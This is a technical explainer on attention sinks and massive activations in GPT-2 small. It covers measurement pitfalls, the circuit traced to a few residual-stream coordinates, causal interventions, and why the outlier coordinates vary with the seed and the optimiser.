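**End-of-text token.** GPT-2's vocabulary includes a token that marks the end of a document, and some tools also place it at the start of the input. Models loaded with TransformerLens's `from_pretrained` function do this by default, but Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokeniser does not. When the token is added, the first position holds the same token in every text and can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text and its standard deviation is zero apart from rounding.

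The extra token also moves every word one position later. If an analyst excludes the first word instead of the first position, the spike remains among the other positions and raises their maximum to thousands. Sun and colleagues added a start token to the input of three larger models. The massive activations stayed in place in the two LLaMA2 models, but some of Mixtral's moved to the new token.

**Text length.** A spike of 3,000 at the first position adds 75 to a coordinate's mean absolute value over all positions in a 40-token text, but only 2.9 in a 1,024-token text. The maximum is about the same in both. If the mean shrinks as texts get longer but the maximum doesn't, this indicates that the average still includes the first position. The sink score also depends on length, because attention in a longer text can spread over more positions. If attention were spread evenly, the score would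 be only 0.14% at 1,024 tokens.

**Reading before or after LayerNorm.** LayerNorm shrinks even the largest spike to about 28 before applying the learned gain, so a maximum near 28 where thousands are expected means the value was read after LayerNorm. This error is easy to miss in the last layer. Hugging Face's library returns 13 hidden states for GPT-2 small, and the thirteenth has already passed through the final LayerNorm. Massive activations also shrink in the last layers of most models, so a sudden drop there could be real, an artefact or both. Recording the twelfth layer's output directly shows which it is.

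**Centring.** By default, the same TransformerLens function also alters the weights so that everything a layer adds to the residual stream has a mean of zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, so this changes the recorded values but not the predictions. A lone spike of 3,000 becomes 2,996, and every other entry at that position falls by 3.9. If those entries were close to zero, their median absolute value rises to 3.9 and the ratio of spike to median falls to 767. A massive activation can therefore fail a strict 1,000-times test only because of how the model was loaded. Kurtosis does not change. Centring can be recognised because the 768 entries of every recorded vector add up to zero.

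TransformerLens also folds each LayerNorm's gain and bias into the next weight matrix. Folding does not change the residual stream, but readings taken after LayerNorm then lack the gain and bias, so each vector has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. TransformerLens has options to turn off both centring and folding.

**Layer numbering.** Ran-Milo and colleagues number layers from 1, but most code numbers them from 0, so their layers 4 to 11 are layers 3 to 10 in code. Entering 4 to 11 omits one layer with a sink and includes the last layer, which probably lowers the score. In plots of the residual stream, this error appears as two curves of the same shape, one layer apart. A spike that one layer writes can first affect attention in the next layer, so a one-layer gap between the residual stream and the attention maps is not an error.

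### A record for each replica

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, seed, training step, numerical precision, attention routine |
| Prompts | Source, number of texts, tokens per text, end-of-text token added or not |
| Reading point | After each layer and before LayerNorm; centring and folding off; layers numbered from 1 |
| First position, by layer | Five largest coordinates with signed mean, maximum and standard deviation; median absolute value; kurtosis |
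| Other positions, by layer | The same entries, plus the coordinates that pass the top-1% rule |
| Onset and decline | First and last layer in which a value at the first position exceeds 100 |
| Sink | S for every head; mean over layers 4 to 11; percentage of heads above 0.3, measured at 64 tokens |

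## How the released GPT-2 small produces its attention sink

A sink score of 0.563 establishes that GPT-2 small has an attention sink, but not which of its weights produce it. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink in OpenAI's released model to a circuit, a small set of components that together cause one behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. The first position embedding enters the residual stream, whichever token is at the first position.
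2. The MLP in the first layer responds by writing very large values into coordinates 138, 378 and 447.
3. In later layers, the key matrices of most heads turn these three coordinates into a key that is nearly the same for every text.
4. Each head adds a learned vector, the query bias, to every query. This bias points in roughly the same direction as the first position's key, so every query has a high score with the first position.

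### From the position embedding to the key

The first position embedding is unusual before any layer has processed it. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured the variance of each position embedding's 768 entries and found that it is about the same at most positions but exceptionally high at the first.

To follow this embedding through the first layer, Ran-Milo and colleagues define the effective positional encoding (EPE) of position i as

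EPE_i = p_i + MLP₁(p_i)

where p_i is the position embedding and MLP₁ is the MLP of the first layer. The formula leaves out the token, the layer's attention and its normalisation. Coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are the ones that stand out in EPE_1.

An MLP is nonlinear, so its response to a token and a position together may differ from the sum of its responses to each. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore computed the MLP step for each token with and without its position embedding, and compared the difference with the EPE. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 at the first position, and the median was above 0.82 at every position. When they included the first layer's attention and LayerNorm, the median at the first position was 0.76.

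Much of the 0.99 similarity comes from the three large coordinates, which supply at least 88% of the variance of EPE_1. Two such vectors that agreed only in those coordinates would already have a similarity of about 0.88. That agreement is enough for the circuit, which requires only that the MLP write large values into the same three coordinates whichever token is there.

LayerNorm then makes these coordinates dominate the input to the next attention sublayer. If the three spikes were of equal size, each would come out at about √(768/3) = 16 before the learned gain, and the other entries would be close to zero. The first position's key would then depend on little more than three rows of the key matrix:

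k_1 ≈ z_138 w_138 + z_378 w_378 + z_447 w_447 + constant

Here z_d is the value of coordinate d after LayerNorm, and w_d is the row of 64 numbers that determines how coordinate d contributes to a head's key. The constant is the same at every position.

### The term that raises the first position for every query

A head computes its queries and keys as

q_i = z_i W_q + b_Q and k_j = z_j W_k + b_K

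where W_q and W_k are weight matrices, and b_Q and b_K are the query bias and the key bias. Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

q_i · k_j = (z_i W_q)·(z_j W_k) + (z_i W_q)·b_K + b_Q·(z_j W_k) + b_Q·b_K

| Term | Depends on | Effect on the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| (z_i W_q)·(z_j W_k) | Both positions | Can favour different positions for different queries |
| (z_i W_q)·b_K | Attending position i | None |
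| b_Q·(z_j W_k) | Attended position j | Favours the same positions for every query |
| b_Q·b_K | Neither | None |

The two terms that contain the key bias have no effect because they add the same amount c to all of a query's scores. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(c), which cancels. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proved that the key bias is redundant for this reason, and Kamoda and colleagues used the same argument to simplify GPT-2's first attention layer.

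Only b_Q·(z_j W_k), the query-bias term, raises a position by the same amount for every query. Ran-Milo and colleagues computed it for every head in layers 4 to 11, at every position of their texts. The values for the first position form a distribution of their own, far above the values for all other positions. The term can also be written as a sum over coordinates:

b_Q·(z_j W_k) = Σ_d z_jd (b_Q·w_d)

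A coordinate contributes a lot only if its value z_jd and the product b_Q·w_d are both large. Both are large at the three massive coordinates, where the absolute value of b_Q·w_d is systematically larger than at the other 765. Ran-Milo and colleagues also multiplied each position's EPE by the key matrices and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the query bias. It was strongly positive for the first position and negative for the others.

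By a rough calculation, each weight has to contribute only a little. For one position to get a 56% share among 30, its dot product must be about 29 higher than the others. With three spikes of 16, a product b_Q·w_d of 0.6 at each coordinate is enough if the signs match. At a position where these coordinates are around 1, the same products would add less than 2.

### Nearly every query agrees on coordinate 447

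Before Ran-Milo and colleagues described the full circuit, Dial tested one part of it by scaling coordinate 447 at the first position up and down by an increment of 0.1, directly after LayerNorm, and measuring the effect on attention. The input was a short advertising sentence with the end-of-text token in front. From layer 4 on, scaling the coordinate up increased the attention to the first position in 99.9% of heads and positions, and scaling it down had the opposite effect. Dial appears to number the layers from 0, which would make these the fifth to twelfth layers.

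If coordinate 447 rises by δ after LayerNorm, the first position's score with query i changes by

δ (q_i·w_447) / √64

and no other score changes. The attention to the first position therefore rises exactly when q_i·w_447 is positive. Dial's 99.9% means that this product is positive for nearly every query, though not that it is large. Plots of the queries' directions showed the same pattern, and so did a longer text about a traveller. Dial did not repeat the test for coordinates 138 and 378.

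One of Dial's plots seems to contradict this result. It shows that in some heads, such as head 0 of layer 7, most queries have a negative dot product with the first position's complete key. Dial found that the product becomes negative only when the key bias is included. The key bias shifts the scores of all positions equally, so it does not weaken the sink.

The queries could agree for two reasons. The query bias is added to every query, so it pushes them all in the same direction. Dial also found that the residual streams at different positions are similar, with cosine similarities above 0.5, so the parts of the queries computed from them should be similar too. Removing the query bias distinguishes between these explanations.

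A head that attends mainly to the first position adds little to the residual stream, because that position's value vectors are short. Dial found that they are much shorter than those at other positions in the middle layers. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement by Wes Gurnee and colleagues in GPT-2 Medium, where the start token's value vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Some neurons appear to switch heads off by directing their attention to the first position.

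### The interventions

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested whether the circuit causes the sink by changing one part of the model at a time and remeasuring the sink score. They used the same 300 texts of 40 tokens each and averaged the score over layers 4 to 11. The table shows the baseline and nine changes. If attention were spread evenly, the score would be about 0.034.

| Change | Sink score | Share of baseline |
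|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.563 | 100% |
| Query bias set to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| First position embedding replaced by the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| EPE directions of the first two positions swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Raw position-embedding directions swapped in the same place | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Token embedding at the first position set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
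| All position embeddings removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Three key-matrix rows (138, 378, 447) set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Three random key-matrix rows set to zero | 0.563 | 100% |

Zeroing the token embedding shows that the first token's identity does not cause the sink. Replacing the position embedding removes the sink and lowers the first position's score to 0.017, half of what it would receive if attention were spread evenly. This would make sense if tokens otherwise attend mostly to nearby text, since the first position is the farthest away.

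The two swaps test whether the later layers depend on the raw position embedding or on what the first MLP makes of it. If m_1 and m_2 are the first MLP's outputs at the first two positions, and u_1 and u_2 are unit vectors in the directions of EPE_1 and EPE_2, the swap is

m_1 → m_1 − αu_1 + αu_2

m_2 → m_2 + αu_1 − αu_2, with α = m_1·u_1

The operation moves the first position's signal to the second position and puts another signal of equal size at the first. The sink at the first position disappears. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that the sink moves with the signal and that swaps with other positions give similar results, but the score in the table covers only the first position.

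The swap of raw position embeddings is a weaker control than it appears. It uses the same formula, with u_1 and u_2 in the directions of p_1 and p_2, so α can be much smaller, and a small change would leave the sink intact whether or not the sink depends on the raw embeddings. The EPE swap is better evidence against the raw embedding as the cause of the sink. It changes only the MLP's output, and the sink disappears even though p_1 is still in the first position's residual stream.

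Skipping all MLPs or removing all position embeddings disrupts the whole model, so these two results are harder to interpret. Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped all the MLPs because later ones process the position signal in a similar but weaker way. Without any position embeddings, the score is still about three times the even share. The causal mask may explain this, since the first token is still the only one that attends only to itself.

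The experiment on the key matrices is more precise because setting rows 138, 378 and 447 to zero stops the keys from using those coordinates without changing the residual stream entering that layer's attention. The score falls by about a third, whereas zeroing three random rows has no measurable effect, so the drop is not a general effect of zeroing three rows. This control does not show that the sink depends on these rows alone, because a random row almost always belongs to a coordinate that is small at the first position.

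### What the leftover sink implies

The first position still receives more than seven times an even share of attention when the query bias is set to zero, and nearly eleven times when the three key rows are set to zero, so other parts of the model must contribute to the sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge this but do not identify those parts.

The percentages also make the query bias look more important than it is, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. If every head behaved like the average one and attended over 30 positions, the first position's score would be about 3.6 higher than the others in the intact model, 2.3 higher without the query bias and 2.8 higher without the three key rows. On this estimate, removing the query bias removes 55% of the attention to the first position but only 37% of the score difference. The estimate is rough because real heads differ, but it suggests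 that the query bias is a major contributor, though not the main one.

Part of the remainder probably comes from LayerNorm's own bias, β. Multiplying β by the query matrix gives a second constant in every query. As Kamoda and colleagues write it, the full constant is

b_Q + βW_q

Setting b_Q to zero still leaves the constant βW_q in the queries. Dial observed that the residual streams resemble one another, which could have a similar effect, since any component they all share also adds a constant to the queries.

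Neither of these explains why part of the sink survives when the keys cannot use the three coordinates. The division in LayerNorm may be responsible, because it leaves the first position's other entries close to zero. Without the three coordinates, the first position's key is close to the constant that all keys share, and its remaining score is close to zero. If the other positions have negative scores, the first position's score is still the highest. Kamoda and colleagues describe this effect in the first attention layer, where the position-related part of the first position's score is negative and the division brings it closer to zero. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same thing happens in layers 4 to 11.

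*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes how to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 by fine-tuning. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first position's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, so a GPT-2 model can keep most of its sink without an oversized vector at the first position. But the fine-tuning may have created a new mechanism, so we cannot tell from this result what maintains the leftover sink in the released model.

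GPT-2's predictions also depend less on its massive activations than LLaMA2's do. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated Sun and colleagues' zeroing experiment on more models and measured perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2's perplexity rose only from 30.42 to 30.57, while LLaMA2-7B's rose from 5.13 to 8,977. Perplexity doesn't show whether GPT-2's sink survived the zeroing or whether the model predicts well without it. Later layers might also have rebuilt the large values. To distinguish these possibilities, a repeat of the experiment would need to record the sink score and the size of the three coordinates along with the loss.

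### Which MLP writes the large values

Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the large values to the MLP of the first layer, whereas Dial found that "the MLP in layer 2" drives the growth of coordinate 447. Dial's layer 2 is the third layer if layers are counted from 0 and the second if they are counted from 1, so numbering alone does not explain the difference.

The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Ran-Milo and colleagues looked for coordinates that are large relative to the rest of EPE_1. A coordinate can be 15 standard deviations from the mean whether its value is 15 or 3,000. Dial followed the actual value of coordinate 447 as it grew to about 3,000. Most likely, the first MLP marks the first position with moderately large values in a few coordinates, and the MLP in the third layer detects the mark and greatly amplifies it.

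Dial traced the increase through the MLP. After LayerNorm, the first position's vector strongly activates only a few of the MLP's 3,072 hidden units. These units have large output weights to coordinate 447, and the weights match the pattern of active units, so their contributions add up. The MLP's output bias also raises the coordinate.

If the third layer responds to a mark from the first, moving the mark to another position should also move the sink, and the EPE swap did move it. The order of the layers fits this explanation too, because the third layer's MLP comes just before the fourth layer's attention, where Ran-Milo and colleagues start their average. Their observation that later MLPs affect the position signal less is harder to reconcile with Dial's measurement, unless they were comparing directions and not absolute sizes.

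A direct test would be to skip only the third layer's MLP and record both coordinate 447 and the sink score. The coordinate should stay far below 3,000. The sink might weaken much less, because LayerNorm's output depends on the spike's size relative to the other entries. A coordinate 15 standard deviations from the mean has a value of 15 after LayerNorm, more than half the maximum of about 28.

Where the jump occurs may also depend on model size. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* attributes the largest increase in GPT-2 Medium to attention in layer 3, not to an MLP.

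### Repeating the interventions on replicas

All of this evidence on GPT-2 small comes from one set of weights. The error margins in Ran-Milo and colleagues' results are at most 0.015, but they measure variation between texts, not between training seeds. Dial's measurements use only two prompts.

A replica could well use a different circuit. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that attention sinks also form in models without a query bias, in models without MLPs and in models without position encodings, so sinks in general do not require any particular part of the GPT-2 circuit. The Stanford models have all of these parts, but they divide their attention scores by the layer number, so the query-bias term has to be larger in later layers to have the same effect.

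The interventions require no training, and they can be repeated on each replica as follows:

1. Compute EPE_1 from the replica's own weights and select its large coordinates with the three-standard-deviation rule. Coordinates 138, 378 and 447 may be ordinary in another run, in which case zeroing their rows would only repeat the random control.
2. Measure the baseline sink score for every head.
3. Apply each of the nine changes separately and measure the score again. For the swaps, also record the attention to the position that receives the signal.
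4. Repeat the random control with many sets of rows. Include some coordinates that are large at most positions but not at the first, since these are a harder test than coordinates that are small everywhere.
5. Record the loss and the largest coordinates after each change.

If the number of coordinates that pass the rule varies between replicas, it is better to zero the rows one at a time, starting with the largest coordinate, and plot the sink score against the number of rows zeroed. Otherwise a replica with five large coordinates would seem to depend on them more than a replica with two, because more of its rows were zeroed.

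Hugging Face's GPT-2 stores each layer's query, key and value weights in a single matrix, `c_attn`, with 768 rows and 2,304 columns. Counting from 0, the key weights are in columns 768 to 1535, and the query bias is entries 0 to 767 of the bias vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues mostly refer to the three parts of the key matrix as columns, but in this layout they are rows.

By default, TransformerLens folds LayerNorm's bias β into the query bias, so setting the query bias to zero removes b_Q + βW_q instead of b_Q alone. The score may then be lower than 0.251 even in OpenAI's model. Running the intervention with folding on and off would show how much of the leftover sink is due to LayerNorm's bias.

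The pattern of scores matters more than the exact values. Suppose replacing the first position embedding destroys the sink in all five small Stanford models, but zeroing the query bias weakens it in only three. The position embedding would then be a common origin of the sink, but how the heads respond to that embedding would vary with the seed. If the sink moved with the EPE in every replica even though the large coordinates differed, the replicas would share the same circuit and differ only in how its coordinates are numbered.

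No one appears to have published a repeat of these interventions on GPT-2 replicas. Dial's retraining runs tracked activations and attention but did not repeat the tests on coordinate 447. The closest study, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), examines a different behaviour, completing a sentence with the right one of two names. It covers GPT-2 small and five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in their seed. For each model, the study tested all 16,384 possible subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

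The five seed models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, and each needed two heads to meet the study's criterion for a circuit, whereas GPT-2 small needed three. Under a stricter threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three. In one language model, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training. The sink circuit could vary in similar ways, so replicas should be compared at the same training step, and preferably at several.

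## Which coordinates become outliers, and whether the seed decides

The circuit behind the attention sink in OpenAI's GPT-2 small depends on coordinates 138, 378 and 447. GPT-2's architecture, training data and training procedure treat all 768 coordinates alike, so the random numbers that the seed produces must determine which three the circuit depends on.

### Why no coordinate starts with an advantage

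Take an untrained GPT-2 and renumber its coordinates throughout the model, so that the old coordinate 447 becomes coordinate 12, and so on. If θ stands for the original weights and Pθ for the renumbered ones, three things are true:

1. The two models make the same predictions, so they have the same loss on any text: L(Pθ) = L(θ).
2. The two sets of initial weights are equally likely. GPT-2 draws the entries of each weight matrix independently from the same normal distribution, and starts every LayerNorm gain at one and every bias at zero.
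3. Adam, the usual optimiser for GPT-2, applies the same formula to every weight, using that weight's own gradients. Renumbering the gradients renumbers the updates and has no other effect.

If training turns θ into θ′, then training on the same texts turns Pθ into Pθ′. Every run whose largest outlier is in coordinate 447 is therefore as likely as a matching run with the same outlier in coordinate 12. Across seeds, the largest outlier is equally likely to be in any of the 768 coordinates, whatever the training texts are. Rounding errors break the symmetry because processors add the coordinates in a fixed order, but the effect should be negligible.

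The sign of an outlier is arbitrary too. A model makes the same predictions if its whole residual stream is multiplied by −1 and the signs of its LayerNorm biases and of all weights that read from the stream or write to it are flipped. A replica is as likely to have its largest spike at −3,000 as at 3,000.

The argument holds for learned position embeddings but not for fixed ones that add a sine wave of a different frequency to each coordinate. With fixed sine waves, the coordinates differ before training begins, and in the same way for every seed, so outliers could recur in the same places. The argument also applies to Pythia, because its rotary positions act on the queries and keys inside each head, not on the residual stream.

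It also requires fresh initial weights. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model that already has outliers, and a new seed does not move them to other coordinates. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), GPT-2's top three outlier dimensions remained the top three after fine-tuning, and only eight coordinates qualified as outliers in any task or seed. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT, started from BERT's trained weights and shares its four most common outlier dimensions. A report that outliers are "consistent across seeds" may therefore refer only to fine-tuning seeds.

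### How often two runs agree by chance

If each of two replicas has three outliers in random coordinates, the probability that they share at least one is

1 − C(765, 3) / C(768, 3) ≈ 0.012

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three coordinates from n. The probability rises quickly with the length of the lists:

| Outliers listed per run | Chance of at least one shared coordinate |
|---|---|
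| 1 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 15 | 26% |

A loose criterion can thus produce shared coordinates by chance. The top-1% rule for outliers at most positions can select up to 15 coordinates in GPT-2 small, and two unrelated runs that each had 15 would share at least one about a quarter of the time.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports the most direct test of the seed's influence. It lists the three largest coordinates at the sink position for two runs of a 51-million-parameter model and three runs of Pythia-410M. The smaller model resembles GPT-2, with learned position embeddings and GPT-2's vocabulary, but it has eight layers and no bias terms.

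| Model | Coordinates | Seed | Three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51M | 512 | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M | 512 | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The largest coordinate differs in every run. The only coordinate listed for more than one run is 399, which appears in both small runs. Two random lists of three coordinates out of 512 would overlap 1.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one match somewhere in the table is about 4%, so this match could reasonably be a coincidence. The two runs' shared training data cannot have caused it if their initial weights were independent.

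Retrained BERT models show the same variation. BERT reads text in both directions and normalises after each sublayer, but its position embeddings are learned, so the symmetry also holds. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates with extreme LayerNorm gains and biases, and found them in different places and with opposite signs in two released checkpoints of the same BERT-base configuration. The standard BERT-base has outliers at coordinates 308 and 381, whereas another BERT-base that Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) examined in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* has them at 218 and 674.

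The outlier coordinates settle early in a run. In Pythia-410M, the final top three coordinates were already in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51M model, the top-ranked coordinate changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which stayed first from about step 5,000. The top three also stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text. The list of outliers is therefore a stable property of a finished replica, though its coordinate numbers have no meaning outside that replica.

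### Why outliers fall on single coordinates

The coordinates can be renumbered, so the choice of 447 is arbitrary, but that doesn't explain why the large value is in one coordinate at all. Apart from LayerNorm, GPT-2's layers would work equally well if the residual stream were rotated, meaning that its 768 coordinates were replaced with another set of perpendicular directions. If rotation made no difference to training either, large features would point in random directions and spread over all coordinates.

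Elhage and colleagues turned this into a test based on kurtosis. One can generate a random direction by drawing each entry of a vector from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector, so a feature that points in a random direction contributes approximately normal values to the coordinates. A sum of such features is also approximately normal, so its kurtosis should be 3. In their 200-million-parameter model the kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations. The test can show that a model favours certain coordinates but can't rule it out, because such a model could still have normally distributed values.

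LayerNorm was an obvious suspect because it subtracts the mean over coordinates and gives each coordinate its own gain. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has a single gain for the whole vector and does not subtract the mean:

y_i = α · x_i / √( (1/d) Σ x_j² ), where d is the number of coordinates

This operation commutes with rotation. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

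Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a very large number to a small one loses digits, so it might help a model to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues mixed the coordinates by rotating the trained model's weights, and the loss barely changed, by much less than it differed between random seeds.

They then inserted fixed random rotations into two models before training. In one, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the residual stream and its inverse when writing to it. In the other, each read and write had a different rotation. Both models learned as well as the baseline, and both had a residual-stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. With the shared rotation, however, the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated vectors that the layers received. With separate rotations, only small tails remained,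 mostly in early layers.

The outliers therefore align with the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, and they become large only when many layers use the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues ruled out the other candidate causes and provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, but they did not train a model with a different optimiser.

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient g and squared gradient g². In simplified form, it updates a weight w by

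w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is the average of g, v is the average of g² and ε is a tiny constant. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses w ← w − ηg instead. Rotating the weights also rotates their gradient, so an SGD step rotates with them. Squaring each entry breaks this relationship. For a gradient of (1, 0), Adam's first step is about (η, 0) in size. After a 45-degree rotation, the gradient is (0.71, 0.71) and the step is about (η, η), which is 41% longer. Adam therefore treats all coordinates alike but does not treat all directions alike.

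Caples and Neuhaus made the missing comparison between Adam and SGD with momentum, using a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD. The SGD model reached the same loss, though it needed about 16 times as many steps, so the difference is not simply that it had learned less.

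### Retraining GPT-2 with a rotated Adam

Kaul and colleagues tested the same idea on GPT-2 models with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages and update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. Each parameter tensor has its own rotation, so Adam's averages no longer line up with the model's coordinates.

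They also changed the attention function to softmax-1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (1 + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

The extra 1 lets a head's attention weights add up to less than one. If all the scores are very negative, the head attends to almost nothing and doesn't need a sink.

The table shows how each change affects the 130-million-parameter models. Kurtosis and the largest values are averages over layers, and the last column is the share of head-token pairs in which the first position receives the most attention.

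| Attention | Optimiser | Kurtosis, first position | Kurtosis, other positions | Largest value, first position | Largest value, other positions | First position most attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Adam | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 1,015 | 52.7% |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 968 | 2.4% |
| Softmax | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 433 | 42.4% |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 318 | 262 | 1.9% |

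Perplexity was between 22.7 and 23.1 in all four models, so neither the sink nor the outliers were necessary for good predictions. With both changes, kurtosis in the models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters fell to about 3 at every position.

Kaul and colleagues compared optimisers in a shorter set of experiments with softmax-1, a single normalisation gain and no biases. Average kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which, like Adam, divides by an average of squared gradients. It was 5.0 for SGD with momentum and 3.2 without. SGD with momentum ended with a better perplexity than Adam, 25.3 against 26.6, but only after training for eight times as long.

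Adam is only part of the explanation. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam and softmax-1 but restored ordinary LayerNorm, average kurtosis was 188. With a version that has a separate gain for each coordinate but does not subtract the mean, it was 381. These results can be reconciled with Elhage and colleagues' finding that LayerNorm was not responsible. Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains and kept Adam, whereas Kaul and colleagues kept the gains and rotated Adam. Outliers appeared in both experiments, so either separate gains or unrotated Adam may be enough to tie them to single coordinates, and GPT-2 has both.

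How Adam produces the alignment is also uncertain. Kaul and colleagues propose that weights with unusually small squared gradients receive disproportionately large updates, because Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. In their 130-million-parameter GPT-2, the MLP output weights that feed the outlier coordinates are very large and have unusually small squared gradients. But a coordinate that is already large could also end up with small gradients, so this correlation does not show which came first. Caples and Neuhaus also list the exact mechanism as an open problem.

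### Whether the sink and the outliers have separate causes

Kaul and colleagues conclude that first-position attention and outlier activations are unrelated and need separate remedies. The table supports this for outliers at ordinary positions. Softmax-1 nearly eliminates the sink but leaves kurtosis at those positions at 144, while OrthoAdam lowers that kurtosis to 20 but leaves most of the sink. The 60-million-parameter models show the same pattern. At the two larger sizes, Kaul and colleagues report only models with both changes, so those results cannot separate the causes.

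The claim is weaker for the massive activation at the first position. Removing the sink shrinks the largest value there from 7,018 to 1,134, close to the value at other positions. The massive activation and the sink evidently develop together, as we would expect from the circuit in the released GPT-2 small. When a model no longer needs a sink, giant values in the coordinates that produce it are much less useful.

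Two effects with separate causes during training can still share a coordinate in the finished model. For example, coordinate 447 could be large at every position because of Adam, and also spike at the first position because the attention sink uses it. Zeroing it would then affect both the outlier and the sink.

With ordinary softmax and OrthoAdam, the first position still has a kurtosis of 446, so its spike remains concentrated in very few coordinates even though OrthoAdam rotates Adam's averages. An explanation based on Adam alone does not predict this. In a 130-million-parameter Llama-style model, OrthoAdam by itself only reduced kurtosis at ordinary positions from 170.0 to 169.5. It fell to 6.9 only when softmax-1 was added. The sink and the all-position outliers are therefore separable in small GPT-2 models, but apparently not in every architecture.

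### How a random initial value can claim a coordinate

Adam and the separate gains can explain why outliers line up with coordinates, but which coordinates become outliers must still depend on the initial weights. Dial traced how this happened for one coordinate in a run of modded-nanogpt, a modified GPT-2-sized model with 768 coordinates. Coordinate 275 came to represent how common each token is overall, starting with the word " the".

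The embedding of " the" started as 768 random numbers, the most extreme of which was −3.72, at coordinate 275. Such a value is not unusual, since about one token in seven would have an entry at least that far from zero if the numbers came from a standard normal distribution. But " the" made up 3.36% of the training text, so this entry alone moved the average of coordinate 275 over the text by −0.125. The full average was −0.22, one of the furthest from zero among the 768 coordinates.

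Training amplified the imbalance in a loop:

1. On the first step, only the output matrix could learn. It started at zero, so no gradient could pass through it to the rest of the model. Tokens that often follow " the" received a lower value at coordinate 275, and other tokens a higher one. Only about 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens went down, but these included the most common ones.
2. On the second step, the MLPs began to push the residual stream towards the output vectors of likely next tokens. Since common tokens now had negative values at coordinate 275, the MLPs pushed that coordinate down on average.
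3. Each input activated about half of the model's 33,792 MLP neurons, so many small pushes added up. Coordinate 275 became more negative at 98% of positions.
4. The imbalance now affected tokens that follow almost any word, not just " the", and the next steps strengthened it further.

By step 600, coordinate 275 had the largest average value just before the output matrix, followed by 573 and 360. If the vector pointed in the negative direction of coordinate 275, the model would predict roughly the overall frequency of each token. The MLPs could therefore push the coordinate down when the next word was uncertain and up when it was clear. A mixture of the three coordinates matched the overall frequencies best. Coordinate 573 had also started with a fairly extreme value for " the", about 2.4.

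This account still needs a mechanism that treats coordinates separately. A value of −3.72 is only about 13% of the length of a random vector with 768 standard normal entries. If the optimiser's behaviour did not depend on the choice of axes, the loop should amplify the whole direction associated with " the", not coordinate 275 in particular. The initial weights may create the imbalance, and an optimiser such as Adam may keep it in one coordinate.

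The architecture also differs from GPT-2's in ways that affect the loop. Modded-nanogpt has 11 layers, six heads per layer and no biases in its linear layers. Its output matrix is separate from its token embeddings and starts at zero, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. Dial examined only one run. The coordinate in that run is related to token frequency, not the attention sink. OpenAI's GPT-2 small may have a counterpart in coordinate 138, where common tokens tend to have higher embedding values, but it is unknown whether it arose in the same way.

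### A test on the Stanford replicas

Nobody appears to have published a list of outlier coordinates for the Stanford replicas, although the five small models allow a simple test:

1. For each final checkpoint, record the three largest coordinates at the first position and their signs, using the same layer and texts for every model. Make a separate list for the other positions.
2. Count the coordinates that appear in more than one model's list. With three random coordinates per model, there is an 11% chance of at least one match somewhere among the five.
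3. Compare the lists with OpenAI's 138, 378 and 447. The chance that any of the five models shares at least one of these is about 6%.
4. Repeat the measurement on early checkpoints to find when each list stops changing. There are nearly 80 checkpoints from the first 5,000 steps.

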